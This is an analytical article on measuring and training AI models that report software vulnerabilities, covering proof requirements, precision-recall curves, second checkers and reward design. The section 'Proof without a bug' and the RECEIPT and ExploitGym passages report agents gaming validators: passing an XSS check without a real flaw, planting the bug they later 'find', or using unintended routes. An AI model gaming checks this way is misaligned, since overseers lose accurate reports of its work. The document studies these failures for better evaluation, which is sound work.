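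XBOW instead plants a canary, a long random string, somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to reach, such as a protected file or database. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly gained access, because it couldn't have guessed the string. *PACEbench* (2025), an academic test of attack skills, uses freshly generated strings for the same reason. When XBOW can't plant anything in the target, it asks for other evidence. For instance, an agent that claims it can insert commands into a database query must supply one request that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. XBOW's software then sends both and times the replies.

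Requiring proof removes the main difficulty with answer keys, because a working demonstration counts even if nobody knew about the bug before. It also makes a penalty for false reports largely unnecessary, since a guess without evidence gets no credit and never reaches a reader. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities from the Docker Hub scan and had about 650 more issues waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest step to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

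In the example with 40 candidates and 16 real bugs, a deduction of 2 led a calibrated model to report 9 real bugs and 1 false one. If the model could prove 75% of the real bugs, requiring proof would yield 12 real bugs and no false ones. Requiring proof yields more real bugs than the deduction if the model can prove at least 10 of the 16.

The argument from rarity is weaker when most candidates are real. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time. If only 5% of candidates are real, as with the noisiest agents in SM-100, half of the findings the reviewer accepts are false. If 85% of candidates are real, about 1% of the accepted findings are false. Proof is most valuable for weak models, or for searches that make many attempts at each target.

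### Bugs that are hard to prove

A stricter demand for evidence excludes more real bugs along with the false ones. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of flaws that let an attacker read files on a server. XBOW could ask for a single request that returns the server's password file, but this would let through more false findings. It could instead ask for a program that returns any file by name, but this would reject more real bugs, because some flaws expose only certain files or need different handling for each file.

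An evaluation's result can depend entirely on its standard of proof. The AI Cyber Challenge required only an input that crashed the program. Peng and colleagues required a profitable attack, which none of their agents achieved. If they had credited only such attacks, every agent would have scored zero, however many vulnerabilities the agents had described correctly.

A bug can be hard to demonstrate if it appears only in a particular environment, only when a person looks at the output, or only with certain timing or heavy load. Such bugs accounted for about 21% of the maintainers' fixes in *PROBE* and 10% of the agents' findings. The panel's rules make an exception for bugs that can't practically be demonstrated. Judges may confirm these by reasoning alone, but only with low confidence.

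XBOW has similar trouble with flaws in business logic, such as a shop that applies a discount twice, and with insecure direct object references (IDORs), in which a program returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. Software can detect that an attacker obtained the record but can't easily determine whether the attacker was allowed to have it. XBOW's staff can plant canaries by hand in other users' private data, and this helped an agent find a way round the access controls of Redmine, a project management system. Planting canaries works only for flaws that reveal secrets.

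Rewarding a model only for bugs it can prove also gives it an incentive to search for those that are easiest to prove. Of the vulnerabilities that XBOW reported, 46% were a form of cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in a visitor's browser. XBOW can check XSS findings automatically on any website. But XSS may also be common, so the figure doesn't show how much the validators influenced the search.

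### Proof without a bug

Dolan-Gavitt recounts three occasions when an agent satisfied the XSS validator without finding a vulnerability. The first time, the validator didn't check what kind of address it was opening, and the agent submitted one that ran its own code. The second time, XBOW had switched off the browser protection that keeps websites apart, which let the agent tamper with the browser's history. The third time, the agent exploited a rule that accepted a message in the browser's log as evidence. He considers canaries fairly robust because an agent can't predict a random string, but thinks fully automatic checks are riskier on targets where XBOW can't plant a canary.

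*RECEIPT* (2026) describes further tricks available to an agent with access to the program's source code. The agent can add the vulnerability it later "finds", trigger the alarm from its own test browser, or use administrator rights that no real attacker would have. The paper proposes a validator that monitors a real browser, keeps its signal inaccessible to the agent, and accepts only attacks that a realistic outsider could carry out.

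Even a successful break-in may not prove the claim in the report. In *ExploitGym* (2026), an agent receives a known vulnerability and must turn it into a working attack that captures a secret string. The agent may use an easier flaw instead, so a second agent reads the record of the attack to check that it used the intended one. The verdict then depends on a model's judgement again. XBOW also finds that some canaries can be captured without any vulnerability. Many applications for home file servers, for example, deliberately let their users read every file.

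Tests that run code can also report a failure when the code is correct. *RTLReviewBench* removed six designs from its source material because their logic was sound and the simulator had caused the apparent failures.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, tested whether models in its own IDOR benchmark flag vulnerable code because it looks familiar, without understanding why it is unsafe. *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) describes the tests, which used one project with 27 known IDORs. Semgrep repaired the flaws that the models had found and scanned again to see whether the findings disappeared. It renamed variables and functions, which shouldn't affect a finding based on the code's logic. It also checked whether the models avoided flagging safe code with a similar structure.

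The five models and Semgrep's own scanner scored perfectly on the first test and almost perfectly on the third. Their scores for renaming ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, with wide margins of error. Semgrep concluded that none of the models was gaming the benchmark.

Some of its other results count against that conclusion. The models found the missing ownership check in the code for downloading files, a textbook example of an IDOR, but missed the same mistake in the code for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep itself attributes this to the models having learned "the canonical pattern, not general reasoning". All five missed 19 of the 27 vulnerabilities. The tests therefore support the narrower claim that, when these models recognise an IDOR, they respond to the missing check and not just to the surrounding names and layout.

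This is also a vendor's account of a single project, which Semgrep chose because it was the hardest of the four in its benchmark. Each model scanned it only five times. Semgrep didn't recalculate precision, so a model could have added any number of false reports elsewhere without affecting these results.

### Leaving unsettled findings unscored

An evaluator can avoid the silence result by penalising only findings that someone has shown to be false, and giving no points either way for those that remain unsettled. Suppose checking confirms a share *a* of real findings and refutes a share *b* of false ones. Reporting then raises the expected score when

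*p* > *b* × *c* / (*a* × *g* + *b* × *c*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the threshold is the ordinary one, however few findings the evaluator settles. If a hit earns as many points as an error loses, a checker that settles only half of all findings gives a threshold of 50%, whereas an answer key that lists only half the bugs gives 100%.

In practice, the share of real findings that checking confirms will differ from the share of false ones it refutes, because one working example confirms a bug but no single test shows that a bug doesn't exist. If checking confirms 60% of real findings and refutes 20% of false ones, the confidence threshold for reporting falls from 50% to 25%, and the evaluator would have to triple the penalty to restore it.

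Confirming false findings lowers the threshold for reporting further. If the author's verdicts in *PROBE* are taken as the truth, the panel accepted every real finding and nine of the 34 false ones, and refuted 19 of the false ones. With a deduction of 2 for each finding this panel refuted, a finding would be worth reporting if it had about a 46% chance of being real, instead of the intended 67%. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 34 false findings.

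Checking also costs more than searching. The panel cost $0.86 per finding. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced its 5,019 findings for $73, and having the panel judge all of them would cost about $4,300. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate a model's precision, but an evaluator who wants to score each finding has to pay to have every one judged.

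## Whether instructions and second checks improve judgement or only reduce reports

Without changing the scoring rule, an evaluator can try to reduce false reports by telling the model to report only bugs it is sure of or by having a second model check the list. Either step will usually raise precision, but so will a higher reporting threshold, even without better judgement.

A precision-recall curve can show whether a model's judgement has improved or it is only reporting less. The curve plots the model's precision against its recall as its reporting threshold falls. For the calibrated model with 40 candidates, 16 of them real, precision falls from 90% at 56% recall to 70% at 88% recall and 40% at 100% recall. Raising the threshold only moves the model along its existing curve, trading recall for precision, whereas better discrimination raises the curve, so the model has higher precision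 at the same recall.

Suppose this model normally reports its best 20 candidates, and the evaluator then tells it to be more careful. Several results are possible:

| Response to the instruction | Findings reported | Real bugs among them | Precision | Recall | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14 | 70% | 88% | on the curve |
| Keeps its 10 best | 10 | 9 | 90% | 56% | on the curve |
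| Keeps 10 of the 20 at random | 10 | 7 | 70% | 44% | below it |
| Checks again and drops 8 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 69% | above it |
| Checks again and drops 5 | 15 | 14 | 93% | 88% | above it |

The second and fourth rows both have higher precision and lower recall than the first, but only the fourth reflects better judgement. It finds 11 real bugs with 92% precision, while finding 11 on the old curve takes about 14 reports, a precision of 79%. An evaluator needs several points on the old curve to make this comparison, unless precision and recall both rise, in which case one point is enough. The points can come from running the model under different instructions or from sorting its findings by stated confidence.

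A better search can also raise the curve. A model that finds five more real bugs will have higher recall even if it is no better at separating real bugs from false positives. Tests avoid this problem when they give every model the same items to label.

### Instructions and information for a code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's code reviewer with guidelines ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Stricter guidelines moved the reviewer along a precision-recall curve, raising precision and lowering recall.

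GPT-5.1-Codex had better precision and better recall than GPT-5, which put it on a higher precision-recall curve. But it was also a newer model, could read the whole repository, and ran inside special scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with context and tools. The comparison can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating a cause. Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5 first with only the proposed change, then with access to the repository and the ability to run code. People graded its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With the added access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Since the model was the same, the improvement probably came from the extra information, but the experiment did not separate the effect of reading the repository from that of running code. Dedicated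 training improved the results further.

The third experiment varied the inference budget, the amount of text the reviewer could generate while thinking. A small budget was enough to catch a large share of known serious problems, and Trębacz and colleagues write that a larger one mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. Their evidence for this is weak. The test used only problems that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it can measure how many of those the new reviewer finds again but, as they acknowledge, can't determine whether a new comment is right. They also don't give a figure for calibration error. The test may overstate recall too, because the problems one model found are likely to be easier for a similar model to find than the ones it missed.

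### Demanding proof that a flaw is exploitable

*The state of AI for security*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, introduced the Deception Benchmark in September 2026 to measure whether models can distinguish real vulnerabilities from code that only looks dangerous. AWS tested 12 models from five providers, including one of its own. Each model saw each sample once, without tools, and had to call it vulnerable or safe.

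The benchmark scores 9,695 samples. In 6,988 of them, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix. The other 2,707 keep the code the same and change its environment, for instance with a network rule that blocks the request an attacker would need to make. AWS generated the samples with language models, tried them on leading models and discarded those the models easily got right. Error rates on this benchmark are therefore much higher than they would be on ordinary code.

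To check the labels, AWS had several reviewers examine each sample without seeing one another's verdicts or the original reasoning. It sent disagreements to an adjudicator and then, if necessary, to a person. AWS removed disputed samples from the scored set instead of relabelling them, and repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the rest. People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. AWS publishes the samples but withholds the labels, and it mixes in 5,127 unscored samples to make the test harder to game.

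AWS tested models with two prompts, according to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*. The direct prompt asked for a verdict, while the proof-of-exploit prompt asked the model to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. With the direct prompt, models missed at most 5.2% of the vulnerabilities but flagged 41% to 99% of the safe code. Their precision ranged from 52% to 71%, mostly in the mid-50s. Asking for proof cut the false positive rate by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed 7% to 44% of the vulnerabilities. AWS considers keeping both error rates below 10% the minimum for production use, and no model did so with either prompt.

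The two prompts give two points for each model, but not the curve between them. One way to fill the gap is to assume that a model's suspicion of vulnerable samples and its suspicion of safe samples follow two bell curves of equal width. The error rates then determine how far apart the curves are, and so the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ((z(H) − z(F)) / √2)

*H* is the share of vulnerable samples flagged, *F* is the share of safe samples flagged, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. For six of the models, the formula gives:

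| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Vulnerabilities missed, direct | Safe code flagged, with proof | Vulnerabilities missed, with proof | Implied AUROC, direct | Implied AUROC, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
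| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Two of the 12 models missed 0.0% of vulnerabilities with the direct prompt, so the formula can't give a usable AUROC for them. Across the other ten, demanding proof raised average accuracy from 60% to 72%, but the average implied AUROC stayed at about 0.82. On this estimate, demanding proof mostly moved models to a more sensible threshold for reporting vulnerabilities. Discrimination may have improved for GPT-5.4 and worsened for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption and is least reliable when a model flags nearly everything.

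The models did better than chance at choosing which reports to drop. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 77% of the vulnerabilities while flagging 58.6% of the safe code. If it had discarded findings at random until it flagged that much safe code, it would have kept about 63%.

With the direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 flagged less than half as much safe code as Claude Opus 4.6. But once the prompt demanded proof, Opus 4.6 had almost the same two error rates as Opus 5. Most of the apparent improvement between the models may therefore come from a better default threshold for flagging code.

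### Precision where bugs are rare

About 52% of the scored samples are vulnerable, judging from AWS's accuracy figures and error rates. Real code has a much lower proportion of vulnerabilities, so precision there will be lower, as in the rare-disease example. If a share *b* of the samples is vulnerable, then

precision = *b* × *H* / (*b* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × *F*).

The results for three pairs of error rates are:

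| Share of code that is vulnerable | Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | GPT-5.4, proof prompt | A model with both error rates at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 71% | 88% | 91% |
| 10% | 20% | 42% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 8% |

If ten of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, Opus 5 would find nine or ten of them and also flag about 410 safe ones. On the same functions, even a model that just met AWS's minimum standard would be wrong in 11 of every 12 reports. A model that found 95% of the vulnerabilities would have to flag fewer than 1% of the safe functions to reach 50% precision.

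These figures assume that the safe functions are as deceptive as the ones in the benchmark, and most aren't. If Opus 5 flagged only 2% of ordinary safe functions, its precision would be 32% when one function in 100 was vulnerable. Neither the benchmark's 71% precision nor the table's 2% precision therefore predicts precision in a real codebase. To predict that, an evaluator has to measure false alarms on the kind of code the model will search, at a realistic frequency of bugs.

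Two precision-recall curves can be compared fairly only if they come from code with the same proportion of bugs. AUROC doesn't have this limitation, because it compares real bugs with false ones regardless of how many there are of each.

### Telling agents that they may do nothing

A needless fix is much like a false report, since the agent acts as if a bug exists when it doesn't. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested for this with FixedBench, a set of 200 real bug reports whose bugs were already fixed in the code. The right response was to change nothing except, perhaps, tests and documentation. Five models, run in various agent programs, made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

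Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The most effective prompt was to try to reproduce the bug first, report if it was no longer present, and otherwise fix it. They also tested this prompt on the original, unfixed bugs and on 150 bugs that a weaker model had fixed only partly or wrongly, with patches that failed the project's tests.

| Model and prompt | Left fixed code alone (correct) | Left partly fixed code alone (wrong) | Solved the original bugs |
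|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fix or abstain | 80.5% | 81.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, fix or abstain | 88.5% | 93.6% | 65.5% |

When the agents had to distinguish a fixed bug from an untouched one, the instruction led them to make fewer needless changes, and they solved about as many real bugs as before. But when the code contained a bad patch, the instruction made them less likely to edit code that still needed work. Sonnet 4.6 was no more likely to edit partly fixed code than fully fixed code under either prompt.

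The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the bad patches came from harder tasks, and the two models solved only about a quarter of those even in their original state. That group could also include an adequate patch that failed an overly strict test. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the first column would credit the prompt with an improvement in judgement that disappears on the harder cases.

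Part of the gain on fixed code came from getting agents to act on what they already knew. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model classify Sonnet 4.6's behaviour in each run. Told only to reproduce the bug and then fix it, the agent recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in 65.5%. When the prompt also said to make no changes if the bug was gone, recognition was almost the same, at 81.0%, but the agent left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. (The classifications are approximate, since the model's labels matched human ones with 80.5% precision and 75.0% recall.)

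Reproducing the bug improved the agent's recognition of fixed code, which was 68.0% when it received only the bug report. Without the project's history and a ready-made environment for running the code, Sonnet 4.6 left fixed code alone only half the time. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 61.5% at the lowest thinking setting to 65.8% at the highest, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

### Filtering another tool's alerts

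A second check starts from an existing list of findings, so it can raise precision but cannot find new bugs. If it keeps a share *s* of the real findings and a share *f* of the false ones, the ratio of real to false findings is multiplied by *s*/*f*, so judging the check requires knowing both shares. If *s* equals *f*, the check shortens the list without changing its precision. For example, if 40 of 100 findings are real and the check keeps 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones, 36 real and 18 false findings remain, and precision rises from 40% to 67%.

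*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) used language models to filter alerts from CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known patterns of weakness. Its precision and recall treat false alerts as the positive class, so a true positive is a false alert that the filter correctly removes. One sentence in the paper's description of the metrics instead defines recall as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities, but the results don't fit that definition. On 58 alerts from seven real projects, GPT-5 had a recall of 0.914, which matches 32 of the 35 false alerts but no whole number of the 23 real vulnerabilities.

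Their results can be converted into the shares removed and the precision of the remaining list, with precision in the usual sense:

| Filter | False alerts removed, of 35 | Real vulnerabilities removed, of 23 | Precision of the remaining alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 | 46% |

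GPT-5 improved precision without reducing recall, so it could distinguish real vulnerabilities from false positives on these alerts. The small model gpt-oss-20b left a list with a slightly smaller share of false positives but removed more than a fifth of the real vulnerabilities. At the earlier illustrative costs of $100 for a check and $20,000 for a missed bug, using it would save $3,800 in checks and lose $100,000 in missed bugs.

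The F1 scores that Iranmanesh and colleagues use for ranking obscure this difference. Because most of the 58 alerts were false, a filter that removed every alert would have an F1 of 0.75, even though it would hide every vulnerability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hid none, scored only 0.37.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also compared a short prompt with a longer one that traced the path of untrusted data through the program and gave rules for the type of weakness. With the longer prompt, GPT-5's F1 on the real projects rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Changing only the number of alerts removed could not have raised F1 that far, so GPT-5 got better at telling real weaknesses from false alarms. This fits OpenAI's finding that reviewers improve when they see more of the code. But the longer prompt also changed the instructions, and it didn't help every model, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.37.

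The sample is too small and uneven to support precise rates. Two projects account for 29 of the 35 false alerts and contain no alerts labelled real. Each alert was labelled by comparing it with the published fix for a known vulnerability, so an alert about a real flaw elsewhere in the code would count as false. On a larger set of 1,974 artificial test cases, Grok 4 had a precision of about 0.98 and removed roughly 85% of the false alerts.

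### Checkers that try to disprove a finding

The gain from a second check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two checks with independent errors, each keeping 90% of real findings and 30% of false ones, would raise precision from 40% to 86% and keep 81% of the real findings. If the second check repeated the first one's verdicts, precision would stay at the 67% reached after the first. AWS cautions against expecting too much of repeated passes because, it says, they mostly sample the same judgement again. Running the code is different because it gives the checker new evidence.

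Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system designed to provide both kinds of independence. Agents called Hunters over-report by design, but each must specify who the attacker is and what protection the attack gets past, and must supply a proof of concept that runs on the unmodified code. Ordinary software first confirms that the files and functions in the finding exist. A separate agent, the Validator, which can't file findings of its own, then tries to disprove it. Findings that the Validator can't disprove go to a second system, where a different model removes duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production.

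Of 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 passed the first stage. Findings from another source brought the total sent to the second system to 13,841. That system removed 5,442 as duplicates and set aside 1,154 as low-risk or assigned to the wrong project, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on.

Cloudflare's figures show how much its system discards, but not how accurate those decisions are. The 42% of candidates that didn't survive the first stage include duplicates, findings awaiting manual reproduction and bugs sent elsewhere, as well as findings the Validator disproved. The Validator's rejection rate later fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to better background information for the Hunters, but a more lenient Validator would produce the same fall. Cloudflare doesn't claim a false-negative rate because it has no complete list of the real bugs. It could still estimate how many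 real findings the Validator rejects by having people examine a random sample of the rejections. If 10% of the sample were real, stricter validation would be removing real bugs as well as false positives.

OpenAI's reviewer is less independent because it shares a model with Codex. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on work written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for work written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The comparison covers only comments the reviewer made, so neither figure reflects bugs that the shared model misses both when writing and when reviewing.

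A test by ZeroPath, which sells vulnerability scanners, suggests that a second check can increase reporting. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 vulnerable C functions and the repaired version of each. Requiring a detailed justification for every finding cut the share of repaired functions that the model flagged from 52.4% to 37.7%, and the model still found about 27% of the known vulnerabilities. Adding an agent to judge the findings raised that share to 43.2%. The model flagged only the vulnerable version in 23.2% of pairs, up from 20.1%, which Walker counts as an improvement. But the published rates imply that it also flagged only the repaired version in about 9% of pairs, up from 3%. Over three runs, the number of pairs it got right every time fell from 64 to 49.

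## What happens when the penalty is part of training

Training can make caution part of a model's ordinary behaviour, whereas instructions and second checks leave the model itself unchanged. Developers now train many coding models by reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, in which software grades each attempt. The model might try six times to repair a function, earning 1 for each attempt that passes the tests and 0 for each that fails. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If all six score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

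What a model learns depends on which attempts the reward scores differently. A reward based only on passing tests gives the same score to a one-line repair and a sprawling rewrite if both pass.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's early work on training models to find bugs used human ratings instead of tests. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then ranked several critiques of it, with instructions to favour those that were accurate, comprehensive and free of nitpicks. Another model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions served as CriticGPT's reward.

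CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, but it reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial points much more often than the contractors did. Training reduced both faults. CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training on bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, so it was on a higher precision-recall curve.

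McAleese and colleagues also found a way to move along the curve after training. Their system searches through 28 critiques of the same code and picks the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *m* × number of comments.

Another comment is worth including if it lowers the predicted rating by less than *m*. Raising *m* therefore produces longer critiques that catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist, without retraining the model. The team didn't know which setting would be best for people using the critiques to grade ChatGPT's answers.

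### A penalty for unnecessary edits

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied how the reward affects whether code-repair models act on bugs that don't exist. They trained three open models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, to repair short Python programs with artificial single-line bugs. One version of the training rewarded the models only for passing the tests.

They then gave the models 1,512 correct programs, using the same prompt as in training. The prompt said that the code contained bugs, which was false for these programs, so the right response was to return each one unchanged. The 4B model did this for 30.6% of the programs before training and 19.3% afterwards. Over the same training, the share of buggy programs it repaired rose from 36.5% to 55.1%. Every program in the training set had a bug, so the model never lost reward by assuming there was one.

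PreciseCoder adds a score for the edit itself. Software divides the model's edit into blocks and matches each block to the part of a known repair that fixes the same bug. It then puts the model's block into the known repair in place of the matching part and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has fixed that bug. Recall is the share of bugs fixed in this way. Precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed, which the software estimates by finding the smallest part of each block that still fixes the bug. The full reward is

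2/3 × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + 1/3 × F1,

and an edit that passes the tests automatically gets full recall.

Suppose the bug is on one line. A model that changes only that line has a precision of 1 and earns the full reward of 1. A model that also changes four other lines, without breaking anything, has a precision of 1/5 and an F1 of 0.33, so it earns 0.67 + 0.11 = 0.78. With tests as the only reward, both would earn 1. The first unnecessary line lowers the reward by 0.11 and the fifth by less than 0.02, so most of the penalty falls on the first few. (In practice, Zhan and colleagues rescale the two parts within each group of attempts, with weights that keep every passing repair ahead of every failing one.)

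| Model | Reward | Buggy programs repaired | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | before training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B | tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B | before training | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
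| 9B | tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9B | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B | before training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| 27B | tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

At 4B, PreciseCoder repaired as many programs as training on tests alone, with more than twice the edit precision. Editing less often would, by itself, have reduced the number of repairs. Measured recall also rose, from 60.1% to 72.9%, but some of that increase is an artefact because sprawling rewrites are hard to match to the known repair, so the share of programs repaired is the safer comparison. The 27B model trained on tests alone repaired 76.3% of programs but had a measured recall of 71.0%, even though a program that passes its tests should have no bugs left to count as missed.

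Edits are an imperfect proxy for claims about bugs. A model may make a needless edit for style, or identify a bug correctly but repair it badly. The test on correct programs comes closest to counting false reports, because the models were prompted only to fix bugs. The PreciseCoder models still changed about half of those programs, from 48% at 9B to 54% at 27B.

### Where the restraint comes from

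Much of the improvement in edit precision came without a penalty. When Zhan and colleagues replaced F1 with recall alone, the reward no longer penalised unnecessary lines, but the 4B model's precision still rose from 30.0% to 52.2%, about two-thirds of the gain from the full reward. The model trained this way also repaired 57.2% of the programs, the most of any version. The recall reward gives credit for each bug the model fixes in the right place, which is more informative than a single pass or fail for the whole program.

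Adding the penalty raised precision further, at some cost in repairs:

| Reward for the 4B model | Buggy programs repaired | Edit precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| Tests and recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| Tests and F1 (PreciseCoder) | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |
| Tests and precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| F1 without a separate reward for tests | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |

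A cruder penalty, based only on the number of lines edited, also made the models more restrained. The 27B model trained this way left 44.4% of correct programs unchanged, nearly as many as PreciseCoder, but it broke 16.6% of correct programs, compared with PreciseCoder's 11.1%.

Including correct programs in the training set had a larger effect on false alarms than either penalty. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged. The only other reward was for passing tests. The 4B model then left 73.7% of the correct programs in the test set unchanged, but its repair rate on buggy programs fell from 55.1% to 50.6%. The 9B model left 71.8% of the correct programs unchanged, and its repair rate fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

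Changing the prompt also had a larger effect than the penalty. When told to check for bugs first and return the code unchanged if there were none, the untrained 4B model left 68.3% of the correct programs alone, and the PreciseCoder version 71.9%. The prompt reduced PreciseCoder's lead over the untrained model from 17 points to under 4 at 4B, and from 15 points to 5 at 27B. Zhan and colleagues used this prompt only on correct programs, so these figures don't measure how many real bugs the models would have missed. Gloaguen and colleagues' results with partly fixed code suggest that the number could be substantial.

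The models' reasoning raises a further doubt about whether PreciseCoder improved their judgement. Zhan and colleagues let the models reason for up to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) on each correct program. The 4B PreciseCoder model reached this limit on 68% of the programs and left 63% of those unchanged. When it stopped before the limit, it left only 15% unchanged. The 9B model reached the limit on 99% of the programs, and its most frequent sentence appeared 195 times in a typical chain of reasoning.

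Zhan and colleagues interpret this as the model testing possible bugs one by one and returning the code unchanged when it rejects them all. They report that the 9B model left 21% of programs unchanged in the quarter where it proposed the fewest bugs and 68% in the quarter where it proposed the most. But the same pattern could come from a model that returns the code because it reaches its limit before deciding. When these models reached a conclusion, it was nearly always that the program had a bug. The models also had only 4,096 tokens for reasoning about buggy programs, so the repair rates and the false-alarm rates come from different conditions.

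### Carry-over to new tasks

The smaller edits carried over to harder repairs. Zhan and colleagues tested the models on 484 programs with kinds of bugs that had not appeared in training, either spanning several lines or sitting inside larger projects. PreciseCoder raised edit precision by 17 to 20 points over the untrained models and the share of programs repaired by 10 to 13 points. Training on tests alone changed precision by −9.0 to +0.1 points.

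Restraint carried over less strongly to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Zhan and colleagues applied the correct repair to each project before the model started, so it had nothing left to fix. The untrained 27B model broke 11.0% of these projects, the version trained on tests alone broke 13.1%, and the PreciseCoder version broke 8.9%. PreciseCoder broke about ten fewer projects than the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance. When the bugs were still present, PreciseCoder fixed 70.8% of them and the untrained model fixed 67.9%.

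Some of the benefit can pass to other models through text alone. Zhan and colleagues gave five stronger models the 9B PreciseCoder model's reasoning about each buggy program. The stronger models' edit precision rose by 4.6 to 12.4 points, and the share of programs they repaired changed by between −1.5 and +4.3 points. Reasoning from the untrained 9B model raised the 27B model's precision by only 2.6 points and reduced its repairs by 7.4 points. The trained model's reasoning therefore contained useful information about where each bug was, though the test didn't include correct programs.

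### A reward for calling code correct

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on a task closer to bug reporting. The model reads a Python function and answers either CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must give a counterexample, an input on which the function returns the wrong result. Half of the functions are correct, and the others have one artificial change, such as a 2 in place of a 1. Software runs the counterexample on the function and on a correct version of it, and accepts it if the results differ. The rewards are:

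| Answer | On a buggy program | On a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| CORRECT | *b* | *b* |
| BUGGY, with a valid counterexample | *r* | impossible |
| BUGGY, with an invalid counterexample | 0 | 0 |

CORRECT earns *b* without any check because tests can reveal bugs but can't prove that a program has none. A developer who rewards this answer will also reward it for programs whose bugs the tests miss. The tests in this experiment would have caught the bugs, but Bottman and Oblomkov left the tests out of the reward to imitate that situation. A false alarm earns nothing when CORRECT would have earned *b*, so *b* acts as the penalty for a false alarm.

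Suppose that the model's counterexamples for buggy programs are valid with probability *p*. Answering BUGGY on such a program then earns *p* × *r* on average, and answering CORRECT earns *b*. Reporting the bug pays when

*p* × *r* / *b* > 1.

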